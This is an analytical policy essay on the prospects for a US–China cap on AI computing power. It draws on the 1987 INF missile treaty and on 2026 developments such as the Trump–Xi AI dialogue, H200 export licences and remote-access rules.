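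Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda by the time Xi visited Washington in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The results were modest. The two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to open a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the talks are not limited to systems that surpass humans. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "AI" instead.

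Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science policy, wrote that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

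Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Bessent said both leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that would work.

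The dialogue's next session was due by November, but neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a session. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

None of these announcements limits chips, computing speed or training runs. "Joint guardrails" could in principle include such a limit, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue.

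### Few licensed chips are reaching China

Washington has allowed licensed sales of the Nvidia H200 to China since January 2026. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy.

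Beijing was part of the reason, because it required its own import licences. In August it approved the first deliveries to two Chinese internet companies, ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

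In the third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. In mid-November the company said it was no longer shipping them (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies as China tries to build its own chips. If each chip cost about $31,000, the 2025 price of an H100, the third-quarter sales came to roughly 77,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025.

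The United States also restricted the rental of computing power. Under a new rule, data centres in other countries need a licence for advanced American chips if they use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

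Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent's department was therefore tightening limits on China's access to compute while he was promoting the AI talks. He apparently saw no conflict between the two, but the rule makes it unlikely that Washington was preparing to offer relief from chip controls.

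### What American experts propose

Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, comes closer than most to suggesting negotiated limits. In passages quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, he argues that one goal should be agreements that put "some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He would also tighten export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and would leave those controls out of the talks. Both the agreement and the controls would then limit China's growth, and Beijing would probably see this as a poor exchange. The quoted passages give no numbers, so they do not show which country would accept the tighter limit.

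MacCarthy and Schonander object to treating the talks as arms control. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share methods for testing models and reducing risks, without exchanging concessions. Their example is a 2024 statement by President Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a policy each government would have followed anyway. They also point to AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, to which Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade.

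They think red lines might become possible later, once the two governments have rebuilt some trust. This is a reasonable view of what the next few meetings can achieve, but it is weaker as an objection to a cap, because the INF negotiators did not trust each other either and relied on inspections instead.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, similarly argues for "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer out of self-interest, and talks would help each learn what the other was doing. Binding agreements would be a bonus. He accepts that this may not be enough if the technology becomes more dangerous.

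Parallel action works well for safety testing, since a country benefits from testing its models carefully even if its rival does not. It works badly for a compute cap because a country that limits its own compute falls behind unless the other does the same, so each would want a commitment from the other before starting. Sheehan's approach could help prepare for a cap by showing each government how seriously the other takes the risks, but a cap would still need the kind of bargain he doubts is possible now.

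Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September arguing that the industry should slow itself down. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. The leading American companies would develop AI more slowly, and the controls would make it harder for China to use the time to catch up. The plan would set a pace for the most advanced AI without requiring China's agreement.

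Some limits, such as a ban on training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, would be equal on paper but would at first restrict almost only the United States. Washington might still prefer such a ban to a ceiling on total compute, because American companies could keep their chips. But its officials would have to explain why they had agreed to a rule that, for the time being, required China to give up nothing.

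### Chinese views of limits

China's official Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, holds that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes the use of technological monopolies to obstruct other countries. In Shenzhen, Xi spoke of building relations with the United States on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", though he was not referring only to AI.

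China's commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as Cold War thinking. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported similar views from Chinese experts, who argued that the Americans who wanted to slow AI and those who wanted to press ahead both aimed to contain China and preserve American dominance. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper that tends to quote experts who agree with the government, so it is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese specialists think.

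Other evidence suggests more varied opinions. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that people in China's technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright. On 16 November the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

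A cap could therefore appeal to some people in Beijing on grounds of safety, depending heavily on its form. The right to match that Washington claimed in 1987 would now suit Beijing. A common ceiling well above China's present stock is compatible with equal rights, because China could build up to it. A freeze or equal percentage cuts would be much harder to reconcile with equal rights, because they would preserve the American lead.

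### How the Soviet conditions apply

The Soviet decision suggested six conditions under which a government might accept a larger cut than its rival. The table gives a judgment on whether the United States could meet them if it had to cut more, and whether China could if it had to give up growth.

| Condition | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement removes a threat that its leaders fear | Doubtful | Probably, if it holds back American AI |
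| The country can manage without what it gives up | Not the chips, but perhaps the largest training runs | Partly |
| Its leaders expect the rival to build up if they refuse | Not soon | Yes |
| They expect the agreement to bring something they want more | Nothing large enough on offer | Chip relief, if Washington offered it |
| The leader can overrule objectors | Partly | Probably |
| Officials can defend the terms at home | Difficult for a common ceiling | Difficult for a freeze |

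Gorbachev complained in private about the Pershing II, and the treaty removed it. The nearest equivalent threat for Washington is Chinese AI. But Bessent has said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. If he is right, a large cut in American compute would make the threat worse.

American leaders might instead come to fear AI that nobody can control, whoever builds it. Trump has been inconsistent about this. In September he compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" who raised scenarios that would not happen, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Two months later he talked about joint guardrails. Even if he became seriously worried, he could reduce much of the danger without a treaty, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.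 He would need China's agreement mainly to stop it from catching up in the meantime.

From Beijing, American AI looks more like the threat that the Pershing II posed to Moscow. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could protect their systems, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. China therefore has good reason to want limits on the next such model. However, its public complaints have mostly been about containment, and outsiders cannot read the notes of Xi's private meetings as they can Gorbachev's.

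**The value of what each would give up.** By the 1980s, Soviet planners had come to doubt that the SS-20 suited the war they expected to fight, but American leaders have no such doubts about AI chips. According to Berkowitz, Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in AI. It is hard to imagine any recent administration accepting a ceiling of 2 million H100-equivalents, which would require the United States to give up 86 per cent of its estimated stock. Limits on the largest training runs would be easier to accept. Amodei's essay suggests that the head of at least one leading company thinks slower progress would be tolerable, provided China remained short of chips.

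China would be giving up chips it does not yet have, and how much that mattered would depend on what it wanted them for. Because of chip shortages and government priorities, Chinese developers are competing along "other axes of progress", according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. If China mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy, it could accept a limit on the size of training runs more easily than one on total compute, because it would still need chips to run AI systems. But some Chinese companies also want to compete at the frontier. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

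The United States showed in 1983 that it would deploy missiles if Moscow refused a deal. China cannot yet put similar pressure on Washington by building up its own computing power. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, and Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. If an American president rejected a cap, the United States would probably still be far ahead at the end of that president's term.

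Beijing has more to gain than Washington from mutual restraint, because without an agreement American companies will keep adding compute, and strict export controls could widen their lead. But it has little to offer in return. Producing competitive chips at scale would strengthen China's bargaining position, as NATO's deployments strengthened Washington's, but it would also make Beijing less willing to give up growth in compute.

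Trump has shown that he can quickly impose burdens on AI companies. On 12 June 2026 his government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and Fable, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. Officials also issued the November chip rule without a vote in Congress.

A treaty would be harder, because it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Trump's party suffered losses in the November midterm elections (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and some senators want Congress to review licences for chip sales to China (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). An agreement without a Senate vote would avoid that obstacle, but a later president could easily cancel it. The companies that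 would lose the most are less united than the Soviet generals who opposed giving up the Oka. OpenAI head Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed Amodei's call to slow down, according to Qi.

Xi faces no legislature that would vote against him. His government has already made Chinese companies do without some computing power by restricting imports of H200s that Washington was willing to license. This is fairly good evidence that Beijing can make its companies forgo growth. But the restrictions appear to serve China's plan to build its own chip industry, and a low cap would hinder it. The companies and officials carrying out that plan might resist a cap more than they resisted the import rules.

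A common ceiling is easy to describe as fair, but American critics could point out that a ceiling of 2 million H100-equivalents would require the United States to give up 12.5 million and China none. Equal percentage cuts or a freeze would be easier to defend in Washington because the United States would keep its advantage. In Beijing, the same terms would look like an official record of inferiority, which is how many Japanese naval officers saw the Washington Naval Treaty.

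These conditions make a large American cut unlikely as long as the US government trusts its lead to keep the country safe. China giving up growth is easier to imagine, especially under a ceiling high enough to leave it room to catch up. But without foreign chips, it would be many years before China could use that room.

### Chip relief as compensation

Relaxing US export controls on chips could give China an immediate benefit in exchange for accepting a limit on later growth in its computing power. The benefit's value depends on which chips Washington offers and on whether Beijing wants Chinese companies to use them.

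Even the H200 is worth a good deal to China on paper, but Beijing has let in few of them, and their value will fall as Huawei's chips improve. Chinese leaders are also wary of depending on American suppliers. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to openDemocracy, the remark recalled the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to accept the opium trade.

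The scale of smuggling and of rental abroad suggests that Chinese companies wanted more compute than Beijing would let them import, so the weak orders do not prove that they have enough chips. Beijing might answer differently if Washington offered Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200, or equipment for making chips in China. Equipment would probably be worth the most to Beijing because it would reduce China's dependence on American suppliers. Washington would be reluctant to sell it for the same reason.

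Relief is also easy to withdraw. The Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. If China limited its own chip production in exchange for imports and Washington then stopped the sales, China would have neither the imports nor the production it gave up. Chips already delivered would keep working, so Beijing would have good reason to demand large deliveries at the start.

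If the United States destroyed 12.5 million H100-equivalents and the agreement then collapsed, American companies could reverse the concession by buying new ones. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Growth by a factor of 2.6 would add about 32 million in a year, and the United States would get about 25 million of them if it kept receiving 78 per cent of new compute, as it has recently. At that rate it could replace the destroyed chips in about six months. Chipmakers would probably have cut production under a cap, so replacement would take longer, and the owners would have to pay twice. But China would recover much more slowly because it makes far fewer chips, so Beijing might reasonably fear that Washington could leave the agreement and restore its lead.

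The missile treaty suggests one way to make relief more dependable. Moscow could count on the removal of the Pershing IIs because the treaty required it. The agreement on long-range weapons was only a hope, and it came three years late. A compute agreement could likewise require chip deliveries and match each stage with a Chinese obligation. A determined president could still leave, but this arrangement would limit how much either side gave up before the other did its part.

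A stranger option is for the United States to sell its surplus chips to China instead of destroying them. Under a ceiling of 10 million H100-equivalents, it would have to dispose of 4.5 million. China could buy all of them and remain under the ceiling, with 6.5 million. American owners would recover some of their money, and China would more than triple its compute. But the two countries' combined compute would not fall, so the sale would defeat the purpose of any cap meant to slow AI down. It would also be extremely hard to defend in Congress.

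McGuire, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep chip controls out of the talks. Sheehan argues that AI safety takes sustained effort, so China would do it badly if it did so in order to get chips. He would have the United States walk away if Chinese officials wanted to discuss only chips. His argument is persuasive for safety research and testing, where half-hearted work is hard to detect. A compute cap depends less on sincerity, because inspectors could check whether a country had kept to the limit whatever its reasons for accepting it. The stronger objection to easing chip controls in exchange for a cap is that China would gain real capability while Washington might not be able to verify fully that China was keeping its promise.

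China could offer compensation too, if the United States made the larger cut. Washington wants more reliable shipments of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and China has agreed to buy American coal (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). These concessions seem too small to compensate for a deep cut. The tariff reductions the two governments are negotiating cover about $30 billion of goods, while 12.5 million H100-equivalents would cost around $390 billion at 2025 prices. Beijing would have to offer something much larger, such as strict limits on its own most advanced AI, and Washington would have to believe that China could build such AI without those limits.

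### Private chips and state missiles

One objection to the comparison is that the Soviet government owned its missiles, while private companies own most American AI chips. Gorbachev could order the army to destroy an SS-20, and nobody lost any income. American companies bought their chips to earn money, and they can pay for lobbyists and lawsuits to fight a cut. The US Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property for public use.

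A company that gave up a data centre would also lose the income from it every year afterwards. A missile treaty is therefore a poor guide to what a cut in total compute would cost, or to how hard its opponents would fight it.

The objection is weaker if it means that governments cannot restrict private AI companies at all, because they already do. Washington decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and in June it put controls on foreign access to one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's chair, has acknowledged that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". The missile treaty also affected private industry, because Soviet inspectors stood outside a Utah plant owned by a private company, Hercules. Soviet state ownership did not entirely remove commercial pressure, because missile designers and factories had pushed for the SS-20.

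Companies may also object less to a rule that binds their competitors. A laboratory that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to the others, but the risk is smaller if all of them must slow down. That may help explain why some heads of AI companies have called for slower development while continuing to build. A joint limit with China would also bind their Chinese competitors, which American law cannot reach.

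The Montreal Protocol, also from 1987, is probably a closer precedent for limiting commercial products. It restricted the production of ozone-damaging chemicals that private companies sold for use in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and richer countries later set up a fund to help them pay for it. Countries with unequal starting points still reached agreement, partly because those with less industry received time and money. But nobody has a substitute for computing power, while manufacturers could develop substitutes for those chemicals.

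A cap that applied only to the largest training runs would reduce the problem, because the government would have much less to compensate companies for, though they would still lose whatever they had hoped to earn from more capable models. Private ownership is therefore a strong argument against requiring the United States to scrap most of its chips, but a much weaker one against restricting their use.
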